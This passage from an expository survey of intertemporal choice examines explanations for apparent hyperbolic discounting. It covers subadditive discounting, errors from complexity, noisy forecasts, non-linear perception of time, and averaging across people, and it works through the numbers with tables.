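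*Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?* (Read, 2001) reports three choice experiments that tested this view. In all three, people discounted more over a period when it was divided into parts than when it was left whole, a pattern called subadditive discounting. None of the experiments showed declining impatience.

Read proposed a formula for these results, which Scholten and Read (2006), in *Discounting by Intervals*, restate. The discount factor for an interval of length L is

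e^(−k × L^s),

where k sets the steepness and s lies between 0 and 1. If s were 1, this would be exponential discounting. If s is below 1, doubling an interval less than doubles its effect, so two halves together weigh more than the whole. Take s as 0.5 and k as 0.1, and measure L in quarters of a year. A year judged whole counts as 4^0.5, or 2, and 100 dollars at the end of it is worth about 82 at the start. Judged as four separate quarters, the year counts as 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the 100 dollars is worth only 67.

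| Interval | Discount factor | Implied annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three months, from today | 0.905 | 49 percent |
| One year, from today | 0.819 | 22 percent |
| Four years, from today | 0.670 | 11 percent |
| Three months, starting in four years | 0.905 | 49 percent |

The answers to the first three questions alone show a typical hyperbolic pattern. But the last row shows that this person is just as impatient about a three-month delay in the distant future as about a three-month delay that starts now.

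A person who follows this formula also never goes back on a plan to wait for the larger of two payments, so she has no use for a commitment device. The only delay that matters to her is the one between the payments, and it stays the same as the dates approach. If Read is right about money, the falling discount rates in Thaler's survey are no reason to expect broken diets or postponed chores, which need some other explanation.

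People in Read's experiments chose between payments, whereas Thaler's respondents named an amount that would make two payments equally good, a procedure called matching. Read and Roelofsma (2003), in *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting*, found subadditive discounting with matching too, so the finding applies to surveys like Thaler's. According to Scholten and Read, every relevant study by 2006 had found the effect of interval length. But they list only three studies in which people grew more patient when an interval of fixed length started later, and five that did not find this reliably. They argue that the three positive results show only that people give extra weight to immediate rewards.

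### Preferences that go round in a circle

In a 2000 study by Roelofsma and Read, people chose between pairs of small sums in Dutch guilders (a guilder was worth about a third of a British pound). The options were 7 guilders in one week, 8 in two weeks, 9 in four weeks and 10 in seven weeks. Many people's choices formed a cycle. In the most common one, they preferred 7 to 8, 8 to 9 and 9 to 10, but 10 to 7.

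A model that gives each dated payment its own value cannot produce this cycle, because the 7 guilders would have to be worth both more and less than the 10. This rules out the exponential, hyperbolic and beta-delta models. Read's formula can produce the cycle. The table uses k = 0.14 and s = 0.5, with time in weeks.

| Choice | Gap | Worth of the later sum at the sooner date | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
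| 7 in week 1 or 8 in week 2 | 1 week | 6.95 | 7 |
| 8 in week 2 or 9 in week 4 | 2 weeks | 7.38 | 8 |
| 9 in week 4 or 10 in week 7 | 3 weeks | 7.85 | 9 |
| 7 in week 1 or 10 in week 7 | 6 weeks | 7.10 | 10 |

These people cannot be acting on a single stable ranking of the four payments, but the cycle does not show which choice is the mistake. Someone who trusts the judgment of the whole period will conclude that they really want to wait, while someone who trusts the three short comparisons will conclude the opposite. The sums were also tiny. Perhaps one guilder seemed too little to wait for and three guilders seemed worth the trouble, in which case the cycle has more to do with how people treat small amounts of money than with how they treat time.

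al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2014), in *Foundations and Properties of Time Discount Functions*, consider whether such cycles come from a shifting point of view. In their framework, a person ranks everything consistently as long as she values it from one fixed date. The person in the table values each pair from the date of its sooner payment, so her vantage point moves from week 1 to week 2 to week 4 and back. If she valued all four payments from week 1, the 7 guilders would be worth 7, the 8 would be worth 6.95, the 9 would be worth 7.06 and the 10 would be worth 7.10. She would then choose the 10, and there would be no cycle.

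### When the whole outweighs the parts

Scholten and Read suspected that the effect would reverse when people were paid well for short waits. Three waits of a week, each earning 25 pounds, might seem less painful than a single wait of three weeks earning 75. This is superadditive discounting, in which people discount more over a period when they judge it as a whole than when they judge it in parts.

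In their first experiment, 120 students at the London School of Economics chose between pairs of payments drawn from 500 pounds in one week, 525 in two, 550 in three and 575 in four. Most students always took the sooner sum or always took the later one. Among those whose choices formed cycles, 12 showed superadditive discounting and 5 showed subadditive discounting, whereas random answers would have given about 7 and 5. That result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

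The second experiment is more convincing. A computer adjusted two hypothetical sums until each student was nearly indifferent between them. Scholten and Read analysed 42 of the 53 students and dropped the other 11, mainly because those students had asked for more money to wait a short time than to wait a longer period that included it. The averages are as follows.

| Wait | Sum as good as 500 pounds at the start | Rate per week |
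|---|---|---|
| Week 1 to week 2 | 542 | 8.5 percent |
| Week 1 to week 4 | 679 | 10.7 percent |
| Week 1 to week 18 | 1,029 | 4.3 percent |
| Week 15 to week 16 | 523 | 4.6 percent |

The weekly rate first rises with the length of the wait and then falls. Students wanted 679 pounds instead of 500 to wait from week 1 to week 4. If they had judged those three weeks one at a time, they would have wanted only about 611 pounds.

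The last row is hard to reconcile with Read's original position. Students wanted much less for a week's wait that began in week 15 than for one that began in week 1, and the difference was statistically significant. Neither wait began immediately, so a special weight on immediate rewards cannot explain the difference. Both the length of an interval and its distance from today therefore seem to affect discounting.

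Scholten and Read built a model that includes both. It discounts the later payment first over the interval between the two payments and then over the time before the sooner one. The discount factor for an interval from week r to week t is

[1 + a(t^c − r^c)^p]^(−b/a).

The best fit to the students' answers had *a* = 1.69, *b* = 0.25, *c* = 0.77 and *p* = 2.07. When *c* is below 1, a given week counts for less the further off it is, much as it would if people perceived time on a compressed scale. Scholten and Read intended *p* to produce the superadditive discounting of short intervals and *a* to produce the subadditive discounting of long ones.

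al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010) objected that the theory was inconsistent and suggested a repair. Their later paper identifies two mistakes in how Scholten and Read interpret the parameters. A positive a does not guarantee subadditive discounting, and a p above 1 does not guarantee superadditive discounting. If p is 1 or less, the function is always subadditive, whatever the other parameters are. If p is above 1, the function as a whole is neither subadditive, additive nor superadditive. But a function that is superadditive over short periods and subadditive over long ones is just what the students' answers call for, so the objection hurts the explanation of the parameters more than it hurts the findings.

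A harder problem is that the results depend on the money involved. Discounting was superadditive when people could earn 25 pounds for waiting a week, but subadditive when they could earn a guilder for each interval of one to three weeks. A discount function is supposed to depend only on time. Scholten and Read eventually gave up on discount functions, and *The Tradeoff Model of Intertemporal Choice* describes people as directly weighing the extra time against the extra money, without working out a present value for either payment.

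### Payments that shrink without any delay

If people misjudge intervals because combining an amount with a length of time is hard, they should make the same errors in an equally hard task that involves no waiting. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) designed such a task in *Complexity and Time*. They asked people to value, for example, "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking took off 4 percent and the experimenters immediately paid whatever was left. They call this an atemporal mirror of receiving $50 in 12 months.

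The correct value of the mirror is 50 × 0.96^12, or $30.64. Anyone who values it differently stands to lose money, and the difference doesn't reflect any preference. The experimenters repeatedly told participants that they would pay immediately, and each participant had a 20 percent chance of a bonus based on one of her answers to the paid questions.

The 500 online participants completed 18 price lists about shrinking payments and 18 matching lists about delayed payments, in random order. To keep one task from influencing the other, Enke and colleagues based their main comparison on whichever task each person did first. They measured impatience as the share of a payment's value that a person would give up to avoid a year's wait, at the rate implied by their answer. With delayed payments, this share fell by 5.6 percentage points for each year added to the wait. With shrinking payments, it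 fell by 4.8 points for every 12 extra shrinkings, so the decline in impatience was 86 percent as strong when no time passed. The regressions in their appendix give slightly different slopes, which put the figure at 89 percent.

People undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times. This could happen if they pulled every answer towards the middle. For example, a participant might start at half the stated sum and move four-fifths of the way to the right answer.

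| 50 dollars shrunk | Right answer | Her answer | Shrinkage per step her answer implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 48.00 | 43.40 | 13.2 percent |
| 12 times | 30.64 | 29.51 | 4.3 percent |
| 84 times | 1.62 | 6.30 | 2.4 percent |

Her answers look like those of a hyperbolic discounter, although every step takes off 4 percent and she knows it.

Enke and colleagues fitted the beta-delta model to the mirror answers, treating each shrinking as one month of delay. They recovered the correct delta, 0.96, but a beta of 0.85 instead of 1. In an ordinary study, that beta would count as strong evidence of present bias. The same method gave a beta of 0.77 for the real delays. Researchers who estimate beta from the shape of the whole discount curve may therefore be measuring largely arithmetic errors.

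People who put a low value on a payment that would be shrunk a given number of times also tended to put a low value on one delayed by the same number of months. The correlation was 0.34 after adjusting for differences between the questions. Meier and Sprenger found a correlation about as high when they asked the same people identical questions about delays several months apart. The result suggests that some common habit of answering affects both valuations, but people's tastes could still differ considerably.

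### Doubt, inconsistency and harder sums

Enke and colleagues also looked for signs of error in choices about real delays. They gave hypothetical money questions to 645 people and questions about food delivery vouchers to another 500, some of whom received the vouchers they had chosen. All the vouchers appeared in people's accounts within hours of the study, so later vouchers were no riskier or more troublesome than early ones. Each voucher worked only during a particular week, which made it hard to save or trade.

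After each list, participants said how certain they were that their true valuation lay within the two-dollar range where they had switched. The researchers call this doubt "cognitive uncertainty". Participants expressed some doubt in 75 percent of the money decisions and 83 percent of the voucher decisions. When they saw the same list twice, they gave a different answer 60 percent of the time.

People's answers were far more hyperbolic when they were unsure of them. As the wait lengthened from about one month to seven years, implied annual impatience fell by a factor of 4.5 in decisions that people doubted, but only by a factor of 2 in those they were sure of. In decisions that were both certain and consistent, declining impatience was a tenth as strong as in the rest. Enke and colleagues infer that errors cause at least 90 percent of the decline in impatience.

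The evidence does not fully support that inference. Someone who cares only about getting the largest sum, or only about getting paid today, will find these questions easy and give the same answer every time. Confident people may therefore have simpler tastes as well as better arithmetic. But the pattern also appeared within individuals, who answered more hyperbolically on the questions they were less sure of, and this is harder to explain by differences in taste. Still, the estimated beta was 0.87 for confident decisions about money, which is not very close to 1, and 0.95 for confident decisions about vouchers.

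To change difficulty directly, the researchers gave 302 people questions in which either the amounts of money or the dates were arithmetic problems. For instance, they wrote 40 dollars as (4 × 8/2) + (8 × 9/2) − 12. Average uncertainty rose from 21.7 to 35.2 percent, the share of inconsistent answers rose from 60 to 67 percent, and impatience declined more than a quarter faster as delays lengthened. Some of this may be due to the 25-second time limit, which the ordinary questions did not have.

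The same experiments link subadditive discounting to error. Participants judged a period of 8 or 12 months both as a whole and in two halves. Implied annual impatience was lower when they judged the period as a whole, by 7.6 points with real delays and 9.9 points with shrinking payments. Harder descriptions nearly doubled the effect. Enke and colleagues conclude that errors account for the whole effect. Their voucher results fit that conclusion, because the effect nearly vanished among people who reported no doubt. In the hypothetical money questions, though, the effect was still a statistically significant 3.6 points among people who reported no doubt, compared with 8.6 points on average.

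### The part that complexity does not explain

A front-end delay leaves the length of the interval unchanged, so insensitivity to length should not affect the comparison. Enke and colleagues compared intervals of four or six months that began immediately with intervals of the same length that began when the first ones ended. Implied annual impatience was lower for the later interval, by 4.2 points in the first experiment, 3.1 in the second set of money questions and 4.1 with vouchers.

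Difficulty does not explain this effect, which was no larger among people who doubted their answers and did not grow when the researchers made the questions harder. With shrinking payments the effect reversed, and people acted 3.8 points less patiently when both payments had already shrunk several times. If the same error affects choices about real delays, it hides part of the true effect, which might be nearer 8 points than 4.

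Either figure implies much less present bias than the fitted curves do. If someone without present bias would value a payment a year away at 70 percent of its amount, then for a six-month interval, an effect of 4 points corresponds to a beta of about 0.97, and an effect of 8 points to about 0.94. The fitted curve for the same delays gave a beta of 0.77.

Errors in judging intervals cannot explain the small effect that remains. It may be a preference for immediate rewards, but the comparison cannot rule out a more gradual decline in discounting with distance in time, like the one Scholten and Read found between weeks that were both in the future. Doubt about payment is a less likely cause here than in many money experiments, because people in the first experiment were told to assume that payment was certain, and every voucher was visible in its owner's account within hours.

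### Whether the mirror measures the right thing

The vouchers in these experiments covered only waits of up to 12 months, so payments with longer delays were always hypothetical. The experiments also used only one rate of shrinkage, 4 percent a step. At that rate, 50 dollars is worth only 1.62 dollars after 84 steps, which is below the lowest amount on the price list, so almost any error will make the answer too high. At 1 percent a step it would be worth about 21.50 dollars, near the middle of the list, and people might not overvalue it at all. Part of the error may therefore be an artifact of the price list, since careless answers near either end can only err towards the middle.

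Other economists have challenged the method, mostly over an earlier study in which Ryan Oprea used mirrors of gambles. Oprea found that people valued a sure payment described as 10 percent of 25 dollars much as they valued a 10 percent chance of 25 dollars, and concluded that well-known patterns in choices about risk come from complexity. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*. They report that three-quarters of the participants made errors on comprehension questions, and that these participants produced the similarity. Oprea replied that participants who made no such errors still showed the pattern in their average valuations.

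*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) tested both mirrors and reports of confidence, again on choices about risk, with more than 4,000 participants. The two methods gave opposite results. Judging by the mirrors, people's caution about small gambles was an error. But the people who were surest of their choices were the most cautious, so judging by confidence, the error was a lack of caution.

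Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they lacked confidence in a risky choice. The top-rated reason pointed to a poor decision in only 22 percent of cases, and in half of cases it was that the chosen option might turn out badly. A person choosing between dated payments might similarly report doubt because she does not know what she will need next year. Enke and colleagues checked that participants did not think the question was about whether the money would arrive, but that check would not detect this kind of doubt. A person can also be unsure whether she values a delayed payment at 31 dollars or 34 without making a mistake. These points weaken the evidence from cognitive uncertainty more than the evidence from inconsistent answers.

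The mirrors of gambles failed mainly because people mistook them for gambles. When participants understood that a task involved no risk, their answers resembled those for gambles much less. The same confusion is less likely with shrinking payments, because half of the participants valued these before they knew that questions about delays would follow. Bernheim and colleagues also found that people avoid options that require a calculation because they don't trust their own results. This could explain why people undervalue 50 dollars shrunk once, but not why they overvalue 50 dollars shrunk 84 times, since avoiding the calculation would lower that value too.

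The mirror task may also be hard in its own way, because it requires repeated multiplication, and few people multiply anything 12 times when they think about waiting a year. The experiments show that errors alone can generate nearly the whole hyperbolic pattern. The correlation between the two tasks and the effect of harder descriptions suggest that errors do generate much of it in choices about money. However, the 86 percent figure compares the sizes of two patterns and does not measure how much one causes the other.

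### Noisy forecasts of later rewards

Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson instead attribute apparent impatience to people's noisy forecasts of how much they will enjoy a later reward. The longer the delay, the noisier the forecast, and the more a sensible person who knows this will rely on what she would have guessed without it.

A simple version produces the hyperbola exactly. Suppose a reward will really be worth u to her, that her forecast is right on average, and that the variance of its error is n for each week of delay. Suppose also that without a forecast she would guess zero, and that the true values of such rewards vary around zero with variance v. The standard statistical rule for combining the two pieces of information, if both follow a normal distribution, gives an average estimate of

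u × v/(v + nt) = u/(1 + kt), where k = n/v.

Someone who cares just as much about later rewards but sees them less clearly can act as if she discounted them hyperbolically. She can also break her plans, because in July a reward due at once is clear to her while one due four weeks later is still blurred, just as in January. With an unknown hazard, by contrast, 26 weeks without a loss make both rewards safer.

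On this account, people choose impatiently because they foresee the later reward poorly, so a clearer picture of it should make them more patient. This doesn't easily explain the results with shrinking payments, which involve no future to forecast. Enke and colleagues therefore think that the noise comes from combining the parts of the problem, not from the passage of time. With shrinking payments, people's answers became more scattered as the number of shrinkings rose. With real delays, cognitive uncertainty more than doubled between waits of less than a month and waits of seven years, but either source of noise would produce that increase. On either version, better information or help with the sums should change what people choose. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber (2021) found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to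 follow expert advice to be more patient.

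## The view that people perceive time non-linearly

A person could care about the future at a steady rate, make no arithmetic errors, and still discount hyperbolically if distant weeks seem shorter to her than near ones. Takahashi proposed this explanation in *Loss of self-control in intertemporal choice may be attributable to logarithmic time-perception* (2005). He suggested that people sense delays according to the Weber-Fechner law, under which sensations such as loudness grow with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount to the sensation. He offered this as a hypothesis, without new data, and noted that drugs such as alcohol, heroin and nicotine seem to alter people's sense of time and how steeply they discount.

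### How a compressed clock produces a hyperbola

Suppose a delay of t feels like a × ln(1 + bt), and a person discounts felt time exponentially at a constant rate k. The weight she gives to a reward is then

D(t) = e^(−k × a ln(1 + bt)) = (1 + bt)^(−ka).

When ka is 1, this is the ordinary hyperbolic discount function, with steepness b. *A neuroeconomic theory of rational addiction and nonlinear time-perception* (2011) calls k intrinsic impatience to distinguish it from distorted time perception.

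Suppose a is 20 weeks, b is 0.05 per week and k is 5 percent per felt week. Short delays then feel about as long as they are, and long ones feel much shorter.

| Delay | How long it feels | Weight on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 3.6 weeks | 0.83 |
| 26 weeks | 16.7 weeks | 0.43 |
| 30 weeks | 18.3 weeks | 0.40 |
| 52 weeks | 25.6 weeks | 0.28 |

Four weeks feel to her like 3.6 weeks if they start today, but only 1.7 if they start in half a year. Her discount rate per felt week is constant, yet because ka is 1 here, she makes the same choices as the hyperbolic chooser in the first section. She takes 100 dollars now over 110 in four weeks, but plans to wait for the 110 when both payments are 26 weeks later.

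Felt time might instead grow as a power of the delay. *The fragility of time* (Ebert and Prelec, 2007) uses the discount function e^(−(at)^b), in which *a* measures impatience and *b* measures sensitivity to time. If *a* is 0.5 a year, lowering *b* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the weight on a reward six months away from 0.78 to 0.61, but raises the weight on one eight years away from 0.02 to 0.14. So someone who responds weakly to time looks impatient about the near future and patient about the distant future. Ebert and Prelec argue that people find it easier to ignore time than money, so incidental features of a choice can change their sensitivity to time.

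### Marks on a line

To test the idea, researchers need a measure of felt time that does not come from choices about money. Zauberman, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *Discounting Time and Time Discounting*, asked people to imagine a day some months or years away and mark how long the time until then seemed on a 180-millimetre line running from "very short" to "very long". The marked lengths grew proportionally less than the delays. Discount rates based on calendar time fell as delays lengthened, but rates based on felt time did not fall over most of the range.

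People who use a line of fixed length to show how long delays feel might squeeze the long ones together because they run out of room. To avoid this, *Perception of Anticipatory Time in Temporal Discounting* (Kim and Zauberman, 2009) used a line on a computer screen that people could extend without limit. Sixty-six students judged twelve delays from 3 to 36 months, then said how much they would need to be paid to wait through each one for a $75 gift certificate. Perceived time grew roughly as the delay to the power 0.72, so a delay twelve times as long felt about six times as long.

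| Delay | Annual discount rate, calendar time | Annual discount rate, felt time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 119 percent | 75 percent |
| 9 months | 68 percent | 59 percent |
| 24 months | 49 percent | 54 percent |
| 36 months | 41 percent | 53 percent |

The discount rate fell by about two-thirds when measured in calendar time and by a little under a third when measured in felt time, mostly within the first nine months. To remove the whole decline, felt time would have had to grow as roughly the 0.57 power of calendar time. Even the partial flattening does not prove that felt time caused the students' answers, because dividing by a compressed measure of time will flatten any falling curve, whatever made it fall. With a power of 0.72, the correction doubles the three-year rate relative to the three-month rate, and it would do the same if people were discounting for risk.

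How much people compress time also depends on how they report the length of a delay. Kim (2010), in *Understanding Anticipatory Time Perception in Consumers’ Time-Related Decisions*, compared several scales. People compressed long delays when they answered with lines or with the brightness of a square, but not when they answered with numbers. Kim explains this by proposing that people also compress large numbers, so the two distortions cancel out. If so, people may be compressing the number 36 in "36 months" and not the time itself.

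People judge time much more accurately when they live through it than when they imagine it. Kim and Zauberman cite exponents of 0.90 to 0.99 for judgments of experienced time, although those studies used very short intervals. The distortion may therefore come more from how people imagine future delays than from a faulty internal clock.

### Whether felt time predicts impatience

If perceiving time as compressed causes hyperbolic discounting, people who compress time more should have more steeply hyperbolic discount functions. Among Kim and Zauberman's students, the power in a student's time-perception function had a correlation of −0.28 with the steepness of her hyperbola. Students who felt all delays to be longer also discounted more steeply, with a correlation of 0.27. Each measure accounts for less than 8 percent of the variation in discounting between students. The second correlation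 might also arise because some people give large answers to everything, drawing long lines and demanding large sums. In a separate study, Kim and Zauberman found a correlation of 0.31 between felt time and discounting, while questionnaires on impulsiveness and self-control did not predict discounting.

Experiments that alter felt time offer better causal evidence. Kim found that men who had just rated photographs of lingerie models judged future delays to be longer, and were more impatient, than men who had rated landscapes. Kim, Zauberman and Bettman (2012), in *Space, Time, and Intertemporal Preferences*, obtained similar results by having people think about nearer or more distant places. But the photographs seem to have lengthened all felt delays by the same proportion, without changing how strongly people compressed them. This raises the discount rate by the same factor at every delay,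 so it can explain why some people are more impatient than others, but not why their rates fall as delays lengthen. The photographs might also have made the men impatient without affecting their sense of time.

Bradford, Dolan and Galizzi (2019), in *Looking ahead*, tested this explanation with real money. In London, 178 people marked how long delays of one day to 52 weeks felt, and chose between 100 pounds and larger sums later. Each person had a 5 percent chance of receiving their choice from one randomly selected question. When delays were measured in calendar time, the estimated annual discount rate fell from 111 percent for a delay of one day to 56 percent for a year. When they were measured in felt time, it fell from 23 to 12 percent, and the rates for delays of a week or more were statistically indistinguishable.

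The size of this correction is puzzling. Bradford and colleagues assumed that perceived time matches calendar time. If a year feels shorter than 365 days, the same total discount is spread over fewer felt days, so the rate should rise. The Psychonomic Society's *How long till today’s cigarette will make me ill* likewise notes that if a year seems barely longer than a month, people discount even more steeply than their choices suggest in calendar time. For the rate to fall from 56 to 12 percent, a year would have to feel like nearly four years. The flat curve therefore supports the explanation less than it first appears to.

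People in this experiment were also more impatient when the sooner payment was due that day instead of the next, and correcting for how long the delays felt did not remove this difference. Inconvenience is an unlikely cause, because every payment was a cheque that the person had to take to a bank. The remaining difference counts against the claim in Lucci (2013), *Time, Self, and Intertemporal Choice*, that distorted time might fully account for departures from exponential discounting.

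A close match between felt time and discounting would not show that one causes the other, because both could have a common cause. Namboodiri, Mihalas and colleagues (2013) propose such a cause in *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time*. In their theory, an animal tries to maximize its reward per unit of time over a window that includes the recent past and the expected wait. How far back this window extends determines both how steeply the animal discounts and how strongly it compresses time.

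### Time inferred from choices

Some researchers instead infer how people perceive time from the choices they make. Takahashi, Oono and Radford (2008), in *Psychophysics of time perception and intertemporal choice models*, fitted several discount functions to people's valuations at seven delays. Exponential discounting of logarithmic time fitted best, which they took as a sign that people may perceive time logarithmically.

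Maturo, Cruz Rambaud and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Characterization of Choice-Implied Subjective Time in Intertemporal Financial Decisions*, inferred a separate curve of felt time for each person. In an online survey, people said how much money now would be as good as 100 euros after each of thirteen delays, from a week to five years. Of the 140 people with enough valid answers, 80 gave answers that don't determine a curve: 61 named 100 euros every time, and 19 gave amounts that mostly rose with delay. For the other 60, the average curve put one year at 614 felt days and five years at 1,596, on a scale where an exponential discounter's felt time equals calendar time.

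These curves cannot independently explain the choices, because any falling discount function can be rewritten as exponential discounting of distorted time, with felt time defined as −ln D(t)/k. Suppose the person from the first section, with a beta of 0.8 and a delta of 0.99 a week, perceives time perfectly. A researcher who assumes that she discounts exponentially at her long-run rate will infer that a reward next week feels about 23 weeks away to her. The assumption alone turns her present bias into a distortion of time. Similarly, someone who discounts only because of an unknown hazard rate will appear to perceive time logarithmically.

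Maturo and colleagues acknowledge that their curves include the effects of anything that makes choices depart from exponential discounting. Researchers can also infer only the product of the discount rate and felt time from people's choices, so doubling a person's discount rate while halving how long every delay feels would leave their answers unchanged.

They also tested how well several models predicted a person's answer for a delay they had left out when fitting the models. The typical error was about 2.3 euros in 100 for the model with logarithmic time and 3.1 for exponential discounting of calendar time. This shows that the curve's shape is useful for prediction, but the logarithmic model is a hyperbola written differently, so it would predict equally well if nobody misperceived time.

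In a more direct test, Maturo and colleagues compared the curves inferred from choices with where the same people placed the thirteen delays on a line from the present to the far future. They found no detectable match. With only 60 people, they could easily have missed a weak relationship, but one would expect at least some sign of a match if compressed time were the main cause of hyperbolic discounting.

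### Reversals, and valuations without a wait

If people perceive time non-linearly, we should expect them to break their plans. In January, the four weeks between the July payments feel like 1.7 weeks. In July, when the first payment is due, the same four weeks feel like 3.6 weeks, so the person who planned to wait takes the 100. Takahashi (2011), in *Theoretical frameworks for neuroeconomics of intertemporal choice*, argues that people who try to discount consistently may go back on their plans for this reason.

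The evidence on money does not fit this prediction well. When Read and colleagues asked people to choose again as the payments drew near, about as many switched to the later payment as to the sooner one. By contrast, when people changed their minds about eating fruit, almost all of them switched away from it. A distorted sense of time should affect both kinds of plan, unless the kind of reward changes how long the wait feels.

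The prediction also depends on people judging both dates from the present. They can then switch, but their discounting is not subadditive, because the felt lengths of the parts add up to the felt length of the whole. If they instead judge only the interval between the two payments, as in Read's formula, their discounting is subadditive but they never switch.

Distorted time perception also cannot explain why people value sums in a nearly hyperbolic way when those sums are shrunk repeatedly but paid immediately. A general tendency to compress large numbers could affect both these valuations and choices about delays, but it would not be a distortion of time.

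### What a person with a distorted clock would want

If the explanation were right, a natural correction would be to apply the person's constant discount rate to calendar time instead of felt time. This would remove her preference reversals, but it would not settle whether she should take the 100 dollars or wait for the 110.

Suppose she judges short delays correctly and underestimates long ones. Her true rate is then 5 percent per calendar week, and 110 dollars in four weeks is worth 90.1 to her, so she should take the 100 in both choices and her plan to wait was the mistake. Suppose instead that she judges a two-year delay correctly and short delays feel too long. Spreading her total discount evenly over those two years gives a rate of about 1.75 percent a week. The 110 dollars is then worth 102.5, so she should wait in both choices, and taking the 100 now was the mistake. Her choices fit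 both accounts, so we can't tell from them which delays she judges correctly.

She might also reply that there is nothing to correct, because what she minds about waiting is how long it feels. But if people judge time almost accurately as they live through it, a distant month that seems short today will not feel short when it comes. Felt length also changes with how a delay is described. Bröder and Krauß (2026) found in *Nailing down the perceptual explanation of the date delay effect* that people judge a wait to be shorter when they see its end date instead of its length. It is hard to believe that how much she cares about next year should depend on which of the two she sees.

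## The view that the curve comes from averaging over people

Researchers often draw a discount curve from the pooled answers of many people. That curve can be hyperbolic even if each person discounts at a constant rate, as long as the rates differ from person to person. Cohen and colleagues point out that the standard model places no restriction on how much people vary. This explanation differs from those based on risk, arithmetic errors and a compressed sense of time, which would each affect an individual's choices.

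Suppose one person multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for every year of delay, and another multiplies it by 0.5. A researcher averages the weights the two people give to a reward at each delay.

| Delay | Patient person | Impatient person | Average | Yearly factor implied by the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 years | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.757 |
| 3 years | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 | 0.806 |
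| 10 years | 0.349 | 0.001 | 0.175 | 0.898 |

The implied factor rises towards 0.9 because the impatient person's share of the total shrinks over time. Her share is 36 percent after one year, 15 percent after three and 0.3 percent after ten, when the average depends almost entirely on the patient person.

The averages produce a preference reversal. On average, 130 dollars in a year is worth 91 dollars now, so 100 dollars now looks better. If both payments are delayed by three more years, the 130 dollars is worth 46.70 now and the 100 dollars is worth 42.70, so the larger payment looks better. Yet neither person's preference reverses, since the patient person would wait for the 130 dollars in both cases and the impatient one would take the 100 dollars in both.

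Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give a case in which the average is exactly a hyperbola. If people's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward t periods away is

∫ δ^t dδ = 1/(1 + t), with δ running from 0 to 1.

The same mathematics turns one person's uncertainty about a hazard rate into a hyperbola, with possible hazards in place of people.

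### When averaging bends the curve

How the group's patience appears to change with delay depends on what the researcher averages. Suppose she asks how much money later would be as good as 100 dollars now. The two people name 111 and 200 dollars for a one-year wait, and 123 and 400 for two years. The averages, 156 and 262, imply growth of 56 percent in the first year and 68 percent in the second, so the group now seems to become less patient as the delay lengthens.

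Averaging over people with constant discount rates can't explain the falling rates in Thaler's 1981 survey, because those rates came from medians. If everyone discounts at a constant rate, people stay in the same order of patience at every delay, so the same person is always in the middle and the median rate is constant.

Averaging also cannot explain a difference that appears when researchers add a front-end delay. If the two people were asked directly about waiting from the end of year one to the end of year two, they would again give factors of 0.9 and 0.5. The average would still be 0.70, so a beta calculated from these answers would be 1. A researcher who instead divides the averages in the table gets 0.70/0.757, or a beta of 0.92.

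In the email experiment by Read and colleagues, more people took the smaller sum when it was immediate than when it was delayed. People with constant rates would have made the same choice both times, however much their rates differed from one another. The same reasoning applies to the Kenyans who put more of their budget on the sooner date when that date was today.

Jackson and Yariv note that averaging can imitate subadditive discounting. In the example, the average discount factor is 0.53 when the two years are judged as a whole, but multiplying the average factors for each year judged separately gives 0.70 × 0.70, or 0.49. But averaging cannot make a single person's choices circular, as many people's were in the experiment with Dutch guilders.

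The effect is also tiny over short delays. In this example, the average weights at one and two months imply a beta of 0.999. Averaging would produce a beta of 0.9 over such short delays only if some people were extraordinarily impatient. For instance, it would do so if one person in ten gave no weight to anything after today and the rest shared a single constant discount rate.

### Why some economists average on purpose

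Economists who advise on long-term projects sometimes do the same calculation deliberately. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considers a planner who does not know which interest rate will apply in the distant future. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent, Weitzman argues that the planner should average the two discount factors rather than use the average rate of 4 percent, because the discount factors give the present value of a future dollar. A dollar in 100 years is worth 37 cents today at 1 percent and less than a tenth of a cent at 7 percent. The average is about 18 cents, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7 percent. Over 400 years the corresponding rate is 1.2 percent, and it continues to fall towards 1 percent over longer periods.

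Weitzman also shows that if each possible rate is constant, the combined rate at any date falls at a speed equal to the variance of the possible rates, with each rate weighted by its probability and by how much of a dollar's value is left by that date when discounted at that rate. The decline therefore comes entirely from disagreement or uncertainty about the rate.

*Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman, 2001) applied the idea to the opinions of 2,160 economists about the right discount rate for climate projects, which ranged from −3 to 27 percent. *Positively Gamma Discounting* (Freeman and Groom, 2014) fitted a standard distribution to the positive answers and obtained a combined discount function of (1 + t/63)^(−2.54), with t in years. This function is closely related to the hyperbola and gives a rate of 4 percent over one year, 2.4 percent over 100 years and 1.3 percent over 400.

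Freeman and Groom object that the economists may have understood the question in different ways. If they were stating ethical views, surveying more economists would not resolve the disagreement, and a steep decline in the discount rate may be justified. If they were forecasting a future interest rate, each answer is a noisy estimate of the same number, and pooling many answers should reduce the uncertainty. Even if the survey held no more information than 12 independent forecasts, the 400-year rate would be 72 percent of the short-term rate, compared with 32 percent under Weitzman's method. Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, adds that no standard social preference generally supports the method, although Britain, France and Norway use it.

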